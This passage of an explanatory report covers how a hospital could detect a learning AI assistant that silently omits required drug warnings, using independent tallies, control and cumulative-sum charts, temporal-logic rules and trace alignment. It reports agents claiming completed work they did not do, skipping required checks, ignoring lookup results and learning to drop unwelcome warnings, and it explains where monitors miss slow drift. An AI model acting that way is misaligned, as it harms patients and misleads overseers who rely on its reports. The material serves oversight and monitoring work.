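The team could not learn from the silent run how clinicians would react. After launch, one clinician wrote that "alarm fatigue is dangerous", and another asked for the alerts to stop. The alert for seriously ill patients with no advance care plan on file went to emergency clinicians 368 times in the first four weeks, and a palliative care or social work consultation followed 31.5% of the time. The team dropped the two criteria that triggered it most often, made other changes, and eventually suspended it because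 of negative comments and excessive firing. Suspending it may have been the right decision, but a hospital that suspends an alert also loses the count of patients who would have qualified, unless the rule keeps running silently.

When an assistant has learned to omit warnings, running the rule silently produces the list of omitted warnings that the dashboard lacks. If the rule logs 1,000 warnings and prescribers saw 600, the hospital can identify the other 400 orders, check whether they cluster around one drug or one prescriber, and follow those patients to find out who was injured. *Prescription reporting with immediate medication utilization mapping (PRIMUM)* describes a suitable log from the silent phase of an opioid and sedative alert, which recorded the patient, the prescriber, the drug, the location and the conditions that triggered the rule.

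Silent running can also expose technical faults. *Artificial intelligence for vascular minimally invasive surgery* describes a clinical model whose AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, no better than chance, in a silent trial. After its developers fixed the problems, it reached 0.85 and 0.91 in later silent data. But a silent trial can't establish what a prescriber would have done with a warning that never appeared, or whether the warning would have prevented an injury. Practice also varies a good deal, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review that found no formal guidance for silent trials of healthcare AI.

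### Keeping the chance above zero

Researchers who run clinical trials of learning algorithms have already dealt with part of this problem. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh et al., 2024) describes two phone apps that decide twice a day whether to send each participant a prompt. Oralytics encourages toothbrushing, and MiWaves aims to reduce cannabis use. Both algorithms keep learning during the trial, but the chance of sending a prompt must stay between 20% and 80%, so that the records always include times with and without a prompt to compare.

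A minimum probability makes some decisions worse because it sometimes overrides the algorithm's correct choice. *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (2025) studies such limits for users who get used to messages, and bounds the loss by the share of decisions that the limits can change. For a 5% holdout, that share is at most about 50 of the hospital's 1,000 weekly orders.

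Both trials also treated too few prompts as a serious fault. In Oralytics, the problem was classed as most urgent if any participant went seven days without a prompt. This alarm is reasonable but doesn't prove a fault, because a participant at the minimum prompt probability of 20% has a 4.4% chance of receiving none in the 14 decisions made over those days (0.8¹⁴). Neither trial detected an unreasonable number of prompts assigned by its algorithm.

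Prompts did go missing for another reason. As Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) report in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, staff noticed on a dashboard that only a small fraction of Oralytics participants had any prompts scheduled. The learning algorithm was working properly, but another program had stopped waiting for its output and sent out blank schedules. Staff could catch this because the dashboard showed scheduled prompts rather than participants' reactions to them.

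Oralytics has a further advantage over the hospital's assistant because its toothbrush measures brushing whether or not the app sends a prompt. The algorithm can therefore learn that staying silent was a mistake. In *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether it had really learned this. For each of 16 situations, they reran the algorithm 500 times in a simulated trial where prompts made no difference in that situation, and compared the results with the real trial. The algorithm had learned that evening prompts helped people who brushed poorly, had received few prompts and hadn't opened the app the day before. What it appeared to learn about a similar morning situation, where people had received more prompts, was probably due to chance.

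A vendor could run the same test on an assistant that has stopped warning about a drug. If the assistant often drops the warning in simulations where the warning is as useful as any other, then the fact that it dropped the real one is poor evidence that the real one was useless.

### Randomising a safety step

A holdout is sometimes an experiment on the patients in it. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes one for medical risk scores, in which the held-out patients go without the score. One example is a score that helps doctors decide which pregnant patients should take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication. If the aspirin works, high-risk patients have fewer complications, and a model retrained on their records will underestimate the danger. Retraining on the held-out patients' records avoids this error,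 but those patients may miss a useful treatment.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that not doing this can be unethical, because the alternatives spread an inaccurate score across the whole population. They prove that the total cost of their approach need grow only in proportion to *N*^(2/3), where *N* is the population size, so the cost would be about four times as high in a population eight times as large.

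The hospital's case is different because its held-out patients receive the warning. The lawful default is to perform a mandatory step, so the patients being experimented on are those who don't get the warning. If the assistant omits every warning outside a 5% holdout, the experiment covers the other 950 orders a week. At one serious harm per 500 missing warnings, this would cause 57 serious harms in thirty weeks. If the hospital instead withheld the warning from only a random 5% of orders, the expected number would be three. Comparing injury rates would be roughly as informative either way, because the smaller group limits precision in both designs.

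Even three serious harms need a justification. Austrian and colleagues typically certified their own alert trials as quality improvement, without review by an ethics board, and set safety measures before each launch. This approach is defensible when a trial compares two wordings of a flu reminder. They also declined to randomise one redesign because they no longer thought the old and new versions were equally good. A hospital that believes its warnings prevent injuries can't claim to be undecided about withholding them. If the law requires a warning, the hospital may have no authority to withhold it.

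The hospital can still learn a great deal by running the learned filter silently instead of the rule. The prescriber sees all 1,000 warnings, so no patient loses one, and the software logs the 400 the filter would have hidden. A pharmacist reviewing those cases would reach 1,500 in under four weeks. The hospital would still not know how prescribers behave when they see fewer warnings, and the filter's benefit is supposed to come from that change in behavior.

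## Counting required steps against an independent tally

A holdout or a silent filter is useful only if the hospital has a complete list of the orders that called for a warning. If the assistant produces that list, the performance rate can stay high while the warnings disappear.

Suppose the invented hospital's assistant normally completes the warning step for 98% of orders and misses the rest because of time-outs and other small faults. The assistant logs each trigger it recognises, and the hospital divides completed steps by logged triggers. The assistant then starts treating some new orders as renewals, which need no warning. It logs no trigger for these orders, so they are missing from both the count of completed steps and the count of triggers.

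| Real triggers | Triggers in the assistant's log | Warnings completed | Rate from the log | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 980 | 98% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 784 | 98% | 78.4% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 490 | 98% | 49% |

In the last row, prescribers miss 510 warnings a week and the reported rate hasn't moved.

### Where the tally comes from

The count of triggers should come from a record that exists whether or not the assistant does its job. For drug orders, the pharmacy's system is a good source, since the pharmacy needs an order before it can dispense anything. A hospital can count admissions from its bed-management system if a check is due at every admission. A call centre can use the telephone system's call records, and a bank can use its payment ledger.

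Even pharmacy records can be wrong if the assistant fills in the order form, because it may label a new order as a renewal and pass that label on to the pharmacy. The hospital can ignore the label and count an order as new whenever the patient has no earlier order for that drug.

Next, the hospital has to match each order to its warning. It can give every order an identifier, then look for a displayed warning and a confirmation that have the same identifier and are timestamped before the prescriber signed. Orders without a match are possible omissions. Warnings that match no order are also worth investigating, because they may reveal triggers that the tally missed.

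The first definition of a trigger is often wrong. In *Development and validation of trigger tools in primary care*, Knoll and colleagues (2022) built a tally of patients with very high blood sugar who had not had a follow-up test. They defined who was due for the test and who had missed it, then revised both definitions after clinicians read samples of twenty records, repeating this until they had nothing more to change. Finally, reviewers checked the tool without knowing which patients it had flagged. The hospital should likewise read some orders that its tally left out, because reading only the flagged ones would reveal steps wrongly counted as omitted but not triggers the tally had missed.

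Such tallies can be very large. *Medical Home Implementation and Follow-Up of Cancer-Related Abnormal Test Results* started from laboratory and imaging results in the US veterans' health system, including about 1.4 million stool tests over 14 years, and searched for patients whose follow-up seemed to be missing. The search flagged 55.5% of the stool tests on average, but the standard deviation was 29.6 percentage points, so the average is a poor guide to any one clinic.

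### Proof that the step arrived

A record that the assistant sent a warning doesn't prove that the right person received it. One veterans' hospital in Houston required an alert to the patient's clinician after every positive stool test, which can be a sign of bowel cancer. Singh, Wilson and colleagues (2009), in *Improving follow-up of abnormal cancer screens using electronic health records*, found that the software generated the alerts, so a count of alerts sent would have shown none missing. But for more than a third of the positive tests, the software sent them only to a laboratory employee whom the system listed as having ordered the test.

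Clinicians failed to follow up within 30 days on 29.9% of the misdirected results, compared with 4.5% of the others. The combined rate, about 12.8%, would have hidden how high the rate was for misdirected results. After the hospital corrected a software setting, the 29.9% rate fell to 5.4%. Singh and colleagues found no delayed cancer diagnoses.

The invented hospital should therefore count a warning only if the ordering software displayed it on the prescriber's screen and then received the confirmation. The assistant's statement that it gave the warning isn't enough. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a flight-booking agent that said it could see the reservation details, although it had not captured the page. It then created two real calendar events and told the user that the booking was complete. The study recommends judging such a run by the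 tools' records as well as the agent's narration.

Omitted steps are a common cause of failure in tool-using agents. In *LedgerAgent* (2026), missed required actions accounted for 70.3% of a customer-service agent's failures, and for 98.7% of its failures in telecoms tasks. In many cases the agent looked up what it needed, met a complication and then stopped or transferred the customer to a person, so someone skimming the start of the transcript would find nothing wrong.

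A plain list of required actions can find omitted steps more reliably than a sophisticated monitor. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, trained statistical monitors on successful runs to detect unusual text, timing or tool use. The monitors missed runs that ended early, but a five-line check for an empty or unfinished last step found all seven, with no false alarms in 30 runs.

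In a larger comparison, Dubey recalculated the totals that agents had reported, which exposed 60% of failures. Also checking that the agent had made every required call raised this to 96%, with no false alarms in 63 successful runs. The statistical monitor detected 54% of failures and raised false alarms on 17% of the successful runs. On 120 later runs, the two checks together still detected 93% of failures. However, the tasks came with a list of required calls, and most of the hospital's work is drawing up that list.

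### Control charts

Once it has a rate for each week, the hospital has to decide how large a drop deserves attention. A *control chart* plots the rate over time with a centre line at its normal value and limits on either side. SAS's *PCHART Statement*, a page from a statistics software manual, gives the default limits for a proportion as three standard errors from the centre line. For a normal rate *p* and *n* triggers, the limits are

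*p* ± 3√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With *p* at 0.98 and *n* at 1,000, the standard error is 0.0044 and the lower limit is 96.7%, or about 967 completed warnings. A week with 966 or fewer raises an alarm. If nothing has changed, a false alarm occurs about once in eight years.

By default, the software estimates the centre line from the data. The hospital should instead supply a known value, taken from a period when staff had checked that the assistant was working properly. If the assistant was already omitting a tenth of its warnings when the chart began, an estimated centre line would make 90% look normal. The chart will also never flag a steady rate of 98%, which still leaves 20 breaches of the rule a week.

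The number of triggers needs its own chart. In the hospital, a fall from 1,000 triggers to 700 could mean a quiet week or a broken feed from the pharmacy, and the performance rate would be 98% in both cases. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* uses separate charts for inputs and errors in a simulation of monitoring a model that predicts low blood pressure.

### Small losses that persist

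If the assistant starts omitting three more warnings a week than before, the average weekly count falls from 980 to 977. Each week's count then has less than a 2% chance of falling below the limit, so the control chart would take about a year to raise an alarm.

A *cumulative-sum chart* detects small losses sooner by adding up the weekly shortfalls. If *x* is the number of warnings completed this week, the new sum is

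*S*(new) = max(0, *S*(old) + (980 − *x*) − 1.5)

The 1.5 is half the loss that the hospital wants to detect. Subtracting it makes the sum drift back towards zero in normal times, and the sum cannot go below zero. With an alarm set at 26, false alarms occur about once every eight years, as with the control chart. If the assistant completed exactly 977 warnings every week, the sum would grow by 1.5 a week and pass 26 in week 18. With ordinary random variation, the alarm comes after about 16 weeks on average.

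By then the assistant has omitted about 48 extra warnings. If one in 500 missing warnings leads to serious harm, the chance that one of these does is roughly 10%. If the count instead fell by three each week, both charts would raise the alarm in about the fifth week, when the count reaches 965.

The alarm level depends on how many false alarms the hospital can tolerate. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same approach for deployed language models, with an alarm when a running statistic passes a threshold chosen to control false alarms. It uses "drift" to mean a lasting change in what the monitor measures, and lists the user feedback loop as one possible source.

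### Splitting the rate

Suppose the assistant stops warning 2% of prescribers, who place 2% of the orders. The overall rate falls to 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96%. That is about 960 completed warnings out of 1,000 triggers a week, so the control chart will probably raise an alarm in the first week.

A smaller hospital with 100 triggers a week would probably miss the same fault. Its lower limit is about 94, and its expected count with the fault is 96, so the chance of an alarm in any week is about 5%. The fault would be obvious if the hospital calculated a rate for each prescriber. Even if the affected prescriber placed only two orders a week, four warnings in a row would be missing after two weeks, and the probability of that with an assistant working normally is about one in six million.

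Rates therefore need to be split by user, by site and by type of case, such as the drug or whether the order came in at night. Splitting them causes more false alarms. If the larger hospital has 50 prescribers who each place 20 orders a week, the three-sigma rule (a limit three standard errors from normal) triggers an alarm whenever the assistant omits three warnings for one prescriber in a week. That would happen by chance about 18 times a year across the hospital. Raising the threshold to four omitted warnings reduces the false alarms to one or two a year and still catches any prescriber whose warnings have stopped.

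Real monitoring programmes have the same problem. *Detecting change in comparison to peers in NHS prescribing data* applied cumulative-sum charts to many measures of prescribing in England. In November 2016, the charts detected an average of 4.9 changes for each regional commissioning group and 2.7 for each medical practice. Many of those changes may have been real, but someone would have to investigate each one to find out.

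### How charts performed on hospital alerts

In *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017) tested this kind of monitoring on alerts at a hospital in Portland, Oregon. They examined five years of records for 226 alerts, or 8,300 alert-months (an alert-month is one alert in use for one month). One researcher looked at a graph of each alert's history and picked out 21 anomalies. The team confirmed four as malfunctions, found that eight were expected changes, and could not classify the other nine.

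Neither the hospital's analysts nor its clinicians had noticed any of the four malfunctions. In three of them, an alert fired far less often or stopped. An alert directing prescribers to the correct order form for a blood thinner fell from between 60 and 100 firings a month to fewer than 10. A reminder to give flu vaccines before discharge was missing for two winters, and a reminder to record cancer patients' height stopped completely. The fourth alert fired at least twice as often as before. The team traced all four malfunctions to mistakes in maintaining the alerts and the records they relied on, so none was a learned omission. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) likewise found that alerts that fail to fire are particularly difficult to detect.

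The team also tried control charts, which suited 154 of the 226 alerts. The charts flagged 18 of the 19 anomalies among these, a sensitivity of 95%. They also flagged 44 alerts that had looked normal to the researcher, so only 29% of the flagged alerts were anomalies. Both percentages are based on one researcher's visual judgment, not on confirmed malfunctions. The team confirmed malfunctions in three of the 62 flagged alerts, but it did not investigate the 44 that had looked normal, which may include more.

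These charts plotted raw numbers of alerts because Kassakian and colleagues judged that counting the patients who qualified for each alert would take too much effort. They assumed that the number of qualifying patients varied by less than 20%. That is understandable for 226 alerts with different criteria, but using raw counts makes the charts much less sensitive. For the invented hospital, the standard deviation of a raw count is about √980, or 31, so the lower limit is 94 warnings below normal instead of 13. A hospital with a dozen required steps could reasonably count the qualifying patients for each.

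The choice of detector also matters. In *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions*, Ray, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) ran six detectors on alerts with known faults at a Boston hospital. Some were *change-point* models, which search for a date when the usual level of a series shifts. Others forecast each value from earlier ones, or remove the seasonal pattern and look for outliers. Five of the six found the anomalies in alerts about lead testing for children and pneumococcal vaccines. The remaining detector, a change-point method based on medians, found the anomalies in an alert about thyroid tests for patients taking the heart drug amiodarone.

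A hospital might therefore run two or three detectors together, though this would produce more false alarms. A test on known faults can't show how many false alarms to expect across hundreds of healthy alerts. The hospital should also test its detectors on declines rather than rises. *Anomaly Detection in Endemic Disease Surveillance Data Using Machine Learning Techniques* compared ten models on malaria data and found that the best at spotting outbreaks was not the best at spotting declines.

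### Screening methods that start from overrides

Hospitals often look for faulty alerts by starting with the ones that clinicians dismiss most. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that the Mayo Clinic applied to about 1,500 interruptive alerts from the first half of 2023. The method ranks alerts by how often clinicians overrode them and how quickly that number was changing. A panel of more than thirty specialists then discusses the highest-ranked alerts.

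The method finds noisy alerts efficiently, since eleven alerts produced nearly half of all overrides. One, about isolation precautions for infectious patients, rose sharply in April 2023, around when the clinic stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. Interviews with staff showed that bedside nurses were receiving an alert they considered outside their job.

The Mayo Clinic team's screening is much less suited to finding silent alerts, because an alert that doesn't appear can't be overridden. If a very common alert stopped halfway through the six months, someone might notice the falling trend, but an alert that had stopped the previous December would not be in the data. When the invented hospital's assistant drops 400 warnings, overrides fall from 940 to 544, so the warning moves down the ranking and looks like less of a problem. The team excluded drug-interaction alerts, so its screening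 would not have covered the hospital's warnings anyway.

Al Wahsh and colleagues begin by listing the alerts that exist. A hospital could compare such a list with its log to find alerts that never fired, but it would still need a count of triggers to find an alert that fires half as often as it should.

### Heartbeat checks

The tally can fail silently too. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, documents 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs. The largest class, eight incidents, includes both steps that never ran and diagnostic tools that gave misleading results. In one case, a new daily analysis job had passed its tests and was on the official list of jobs, but nobody had added it to the schedule. It never ran, so it left no error message or log.

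The longest silent failure lasted 60 days and involved a backup that ran but did not succeed. The tools that might have explained the failure lacked the necessary permissions and returned empty results that looked normal. A hospital's tally could go wrong in the same way if it lost access to the pharmacy database and recorded zero missing warnings.

A *heartbeat check* detects when a job has stopped. Each time the job finishes, it updates a file, and a separate job raises an alarm if the file is too old. Wu added one after a monitoring program stayed down for seven days because nothing was checking it. The alarm also needs its own route. During a nine-hour outage of the assistant's message gateway, three separate alarms failed, partly because a quiet-hours filter blocked even the emergency channel. The hospital should send its alarms by pager or telephone rather than through the assistant.

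The flow of triggers can also show whether the feed is working. With 1,000 orders a week, a whole day without one almost certainly means the feed has broken. For a drug that prescribers order four times a week on average, there is about a 2% chance of a week with no orders even when the feed is working, so one empty week is weak evidence of a fault. Two empty weeks in a row are much stronger evidence, because the chance of that is about 0.03%.

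A heartbeat shows only that a job finished. In Wu's system, 67 checks ran empty code for months and passed every time. Wu found them after breaking something to test a new check, which still passed. The hospital can test its tally by deleting a few warnings from a copy of the data and seeing whether the tally reports them as missing.

Wu's evidence comes from a single system whose operator also classified the failures. People reading the assistant's output discovered about 70% of them, for example by noticing that a daily report hadn't arrived. The hospital can't rely on readers to catch omissions, since prescribers are unlikely to report missing warnings.

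### Moving baselines

An assistant that keeps learning will change in acceptable ways, and a chart with a fixed centre line may flag each change as a fault. One answer is to recalculate the centre line from recent weeks. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, show in simulations that this avoids false alarms when agents learn from their surroundings, but also lets harmful behaviour pass if it grows slowly enough. They conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off.

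Suppose the hospital sets its centre line at the average of the previous eight weeks, and the assistant omits one more warning each week than the week before. Each week's count is on average 4.5 below the centre line, within the limit of 13. The chart might raise an alarm once or twice a year, which staff could easily attribute to chance. After a year, the assistant would be omitting 72 warnings a week instead of 20. If the centre line were instead fixed at 980, the average count would cross the limit in week 14.

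The trade-off is less severe for a required step than for behaviour in general, because the rule sets the target and the assistant's learning is no reason to lower it. The hospital can keep the centre line fixed and change it only when the rule changes, noting the date and the reason. The problem is harder for monitors that learn what normal behaviour looks like. When Dubey calibrated one on a language model and applied it to another, it did little better than chance, and worked well only after recalibration on the new model. Every monitor that reacted to surprising steps missed slow drift away from the agent's goal.

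A fixed baseline doesn't help if the chart measures the wrong thing. *Impact of clinical decision support on controlled substance prescribing* used 2016 as the baseline for monthly charts of how often opioid alerts influenced prescribers' decisions. These charts are a sensible way to measure whether alerts work, but not whether they appear.

### Keeping up with updates

Weekly charts are too slow for an assistant that changes several times a day. If the hospital's vendor retrained it every five hours, as Cursor does with Composer, there would be about 30 triggers per version. Under the three-sigma rule, three omissions among those 30 would raise an alarm, and chance alone would cause nearly 40 alarms a year.

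A better method is to keep one cumulative sum across all the versions and update it after every order. Suppose the hospital wants to know quickly if the omission rate rises from 2% to 10%. Each omission adds ln(0.10/0.02), or 1.61, to the sum, and each completed warning adds ln(0.90/0.98), or −0.085, so one omission offsets about 19 completed warnings. The sum again never goes below zero. With the alarm set at about 7.3, the hospital can expect roughly one false alarm a year and would detect the rise after about 80 orders on average, or within about three versions.

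The log should record which version handled each order, because the version that caused the alarm may already be out of use when staff investigate. If the pharmacy sends its data for the tally only once a night, the vendor will release about five versions between counts, so the hospital needs either more frequent data or less frequent updates.

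## Checking and enforcing a written protocol, step by step

To find where the assistant departed from the protocol, someone has to examine the *trace*, the ordered record of what the assistant read, said and did in one case. A weekly count can show that 40 orders had no warning, but not where the departure happened.

Searching traces for a missing step is awkward because a search finds only what is there. *Insights Generator* (2026) describes AI agents that look for problems in other agents' traces. These agents are told to imagine the text an agent would have produced if it had done the step, search for it, and compare the cases that have it with those that don't. A written protocol removes some of the guesswork because it already specifies what should be there.

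Agents often skip steps that can't be seen in the finished work. In *VISTA* (2026), coding agents were told to build web applications from designs and to check every page against the design. In 73.0% of runs, the traces contained no such check. The agents did follow instructions about which software to use, and anyone could verify that from the result.

### Two rules in temporal logic

*Linear temporal logic* is a notation for statements about the order of events. It needs only a few symbols here:

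- ¬A means that A is not happening.
- A → B means that if A happens, B must hold.
- **F** A means that A happens now or at some later point.
- **G** A means that A holds at every point from now on.
- A **W** B means that A holds until B happens, or throughout if B never happens.

Suppose the invented hospital's assistant must check the patient's other medicines before it sends an order for a listed drug to the pharmacy. If *x* stands for one particular order, the rule "no order before the check" becomes

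¬send(*x*) **W** check(*x*)

An order that the prescriber abandons needs no check, and the rule allows for that. The second rule, that a warning eventually follows every trigger, becomes

**G**(trigger(*x*) → **F** warn(*x*))

Without the *x*, the rule would let the hospital's assistant check one patient's medicines in the morning and then send everyone's orders for the rest of the day. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), a system that holds AI agents to written manuals, gives the example of a travel agent that must check the distance before booking. A check of the route from Toronto to Chicago must not count for Toronto to Montreal.

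In the following case, the assistant checks the medicines and sends the order but never shows the warning.

| Event | No order before the check | A warning follows every trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriber enters the order | True so far | False so far |
| Assistant checks other medicines | True for good | False so far |
| Assistant sends the order | True for good | False so far |
| Case closes | True for good | False for good |

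If the assistant had sent the order before the check, it would have broken the first rule immediately and permanently. The second rule can still be met because the warning might come later. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) calls such a rule temporarily false, and makes it permanently false only when someone declares the trace complete. *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (2018) explains that "eventually" is usually a strong operator, meaning every outstanding obligation must be met before the trace ends. A trace that the hospital cuts off too early will therefore show an omission even if the assistant was going to perform the step later.

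The hospital therefore has to set a deadline or define the end of a case. Suppose the assistant must also notify the patient's family doctor within 24 hours of each order. With 1,000 orders spread evenly over the week, about 143 are less than a day old at any time. A report of every order without a notice would include many of these, although none is late. The report should cover only orders more than 24 hours old.

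Sometimes the hospital can avoid waiting by tying the step to a later action. The rule ¬send(*x*) **W** confirm(*x*) forbids the assistant from sending an order until the prescriber has confirmed the warning, and software can check it when the assistant tries to send. But an assistant that never sends anything also satisfies this rule, so the hospital needs a separate rule that the order must eventually go out. Both "eventually" rules hold automatically if the trace contains no trigger, so the triggers must come from an independent record.

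### Aligning a trace with a model

*Conformance checking* compares traces with a model of the whole process, usually a diagram of the permitted sequences of steps. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026) describes *alignments* as the state-of-the-art technique. An alignment pairs steps in the model with events in the trace and leaves a gap wherever a step or event has no match.

| | | | | | |
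|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Enter order | Check | Warn | Confirm | Send |
| Trace | Enter order | Check | – | – | Send |

The gaps in the second row are skipped steps. Each gap adds a penalty, and the software looks for the alignment with the lowest total penalty. If the penalty is 1 per gap, the total for this alignment is 2.

The choice of costs can change the diagnosis. Suppose the assistant sends the order and then shows the warning, with no confirmation. One alignment counts a skipped warning, a skipped confirmation, and an extra warning at the end. Another counts an order sent too early, a skipped confirmation, and a failure to send the order at the right point. Both cost 3. If the hospital raises the cost of a skipped warning to 3 because warnings are important, the first alignment costs 5, so the software picks the second and reports no skipped warning. The costs should therefore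 reflect how likely each deviation is, and the hospital should rate the seriousness of deviations separately.

According to *Computational Complexity of Alignments*, the deviations found by conformance checking can reveal inefficiencies and regulatory violations, but also good practices that nobody thought of when designing the process.

Alignments need a list of named events, which a tool's log provides but free text does not. *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (2025) applies alignments to language models' mathematical reasoning by sorting the text into 20 activities, such as justifying a step. A hospital that wanted to align conversations would also have to decide which sentences count as a warning.

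### Violations behind successful results

An agent can break a protocol and still produce the right result. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how often this happens on τ-bench, which tests agents serving simulated airline and retail customers. The runs they examined could count as successful if the agent left the company's database in the right state. Their method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, adds six conditions and disqualifies any run that fails one of them. The agent must follow the company's rules, state them correctly, do what it claims to have done, report data accurately, respect the customer's wishes and answer every question.

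| Model | Retail successes | After the six conditions | Airline successes | After the six conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes involved at least one violation. Mistral did better than Kimi in retail before the conditions applied, but worse afterwards. When each model attempted every task four times, no model met all the conditions on all four attempts for more than 24% of tasks.

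Many of the violations were false statements, such as a wrong fare or an invented rule, so these figures are not rates of omitted steps. Some violations were omissions, though. In seven of GPT-5's 32 flagged airline successes, the agent did not carry out a transfer or cancellation that the customer had agreed to.

The results also depend on GPT-5, which judged every run, including its own. Cao and colleagues read all 131 flagged successes in the airline tasks and confirmed 124. They did not do the same for runs that GPT-5 had passed, so nobody knows how many violations it missed.

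Their reading also exposed faults in the benchmark. In one task, a simulated customer wanted to cancel a ticket that the rules didn't allow her to cancel. GPT-5 refused and offered a new booking. The customer accepted but ended the conversation in the same message, so GPT-5 had no chance to make the booking. The run counted as a success because the database had not changed, and would have counted as a failure if the booking had gone through. A test can therefore cause an apparent omission and even count it as a success.

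Temporal rules can score many steps without a judge. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) tested seven models on 12 kinds of workflow that required between 2 and 50 tool calls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94.4% of runs but passed only 15.3% of the checks on the overall order of its calls. Qwen3-Next-80B followed the procedures better but gave the right answer in only 43.3% of runs. The tools only did arithmetic, so these rates may not carry over to real work, but they show that a correct answer can be weak evidence that a model followed the procedure.

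Each run's compliance score is

1 − (weight of the broken rules) / (weight of all the rules)

This is a reasonable way to compare models, but not to monitor a mandatory step. If the hospital had 20 rules of equal weight, an assistant that never showed the warning could score 0.95. The hospital should report each mandatory step separately.

Dubey's check for an empty or unfinished last step is simpler still. It caught all seven early endings, but seven is a small sample. A check that catches 65% of such failures would catch all seven about 5% of the time. The check is also not designed to find other failures, such as the made-up counts in three of the same 30 runs. An assistant that skipped the interaction warning but finished the order would pass it too.

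### Steps performed in name only

An assistant can also perform a step in a way that defeats its purpose, such as by giving a warning that users don't notice. Learning from users can encourage this, because an unnoticed warning doesn't annoy them. A rule can detect some of these cases, but others need a person or a language model to judge them.

| Step in name only | What a rule can compare | What needs a judge |
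|---|---|---|
| The assistant claims to have notified the pharmacist but sent nothing | The trigger and the messaging system's records | Nothing |
| The warning is buried in a long summary | Its position, length and wording | Whether a prescriber would notice and understand it |
| The assistant runs the check and ignores the result | The result and the values the assistant enters next | Whether the assistant's free text reflects the result |

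For the unsent message, a rule that requires a record of delivery is enough.

Ignored results can be very common. Anand and colleagues examined a benchmark task in which an agent has to look up a patient's details, such as whether the insurance is valid, and then register the patient with the results. Qwen3, a small open model, made the lookups but entered something else in 68% of the runs that the benchmark scored as successful, and Llama 3.1 did so in 48%. The benchmark accepted these runs because neither its scorer nor its simulated registration tool read the values that the agents entered. When a rule blocked any registration that didn't match the lookups, none of the successful runs had this problem.

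Free text is harder for a rule to check. In one of the airline cases that Cao and colleagues read, a customer claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed her as a regular member, but then transferred her to a human with a note describing her as a Gold member. A rule could search the note for that phrase, but not for every wording that contradicts a lookup. The hospital's assistant might similarly find a severe drug interaction and tell the prescriber that the combination is "generally well tolerated".

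An answer can also pass a rule about its text for the wrong reason. Elkoussy and Perez required every file name, identifier and number in an answer about computer code to appear in something the agent had read. A refusal contains none of these, so it passes automatically. When the researchers told the models to answer only from evidence, more answers passed, but for the two larger models most of the extra passes were refusals.

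### Measuring the judge's errors

Percent agreement with another method is a poor measure of a judge's accuracy when most cases get the same verdict. Elkoussy and Perez's rule agreed with a language-model judge on 77.6% of traces. But the rule classified 20.9% of answers as supported by evidence and the judge only 6.4%, so they would have agreed on about 75% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.09.

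It is better to measure what share of real failures the judge catches and what share of good cases it wrongly flags. Dubey first assumed rates of 90% and 2%, but measured 54.8% and 5.2% for a real judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge caught every agent that had wandered from its goal but only 18% of those that had absorbed corrupted data, so its overall catch rate depends on the mix of failures.

Suppose the hospital used a judge with those measured rates on 1,000 warnings a week, of which 50 are buried. On average, the judge would flag 27.4 of the buried warnings and 49.4 of the clear ones, or 76.8 in total. Nearly two-thirds of its flags would be wrong, and it would miss about 23 buried warnings. The hospital can still estimate the true share of buried warnings:

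(flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate) = (0.0768 − 0.052) / (0.548 − 0.052) = 0.05

This estimate is only as accurate as the two error rates. Dubey's data are compatible with a false-alarm rate from 2% to 13%. The same number of flags would mean that 10.8% of warnings were buried if the false-alarm rate were 2%, and that none were if it were 7.7%.

To measure both rates, people should label random samples of flagged and unflagged cases without seeing the judge's verdicts. The unflagged sample has to be large because only about 2.4% of unflagged cases here are buried warnings. A sample of 100 has an 8% chance of containing no buried warnings.

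The hospital can also give the judge less to do. In *ContractEval*, Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) inserted omissions and other structural faults into test cases and found that language-model judges missed many of them, even when they saw the trace. A program that compared the duties active in each case with the recorded steps found every fault when both lists were correct. When a language model extracted the lists, the method kept much of its advantage but became sensitive to calibration. The hospital's judge could assess only whether a message states the interaction clearly, and a rule could determine whether the message was due and arrived in time.

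### Enforcing the rules

The same rules can prevent an omission instead of reporting it afterwards. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tests four short programs called *gates*. When an agent tries to change a booking, a gate compares the proposed change with the database and, without using a language model, either allows it or rejects it with a reason.

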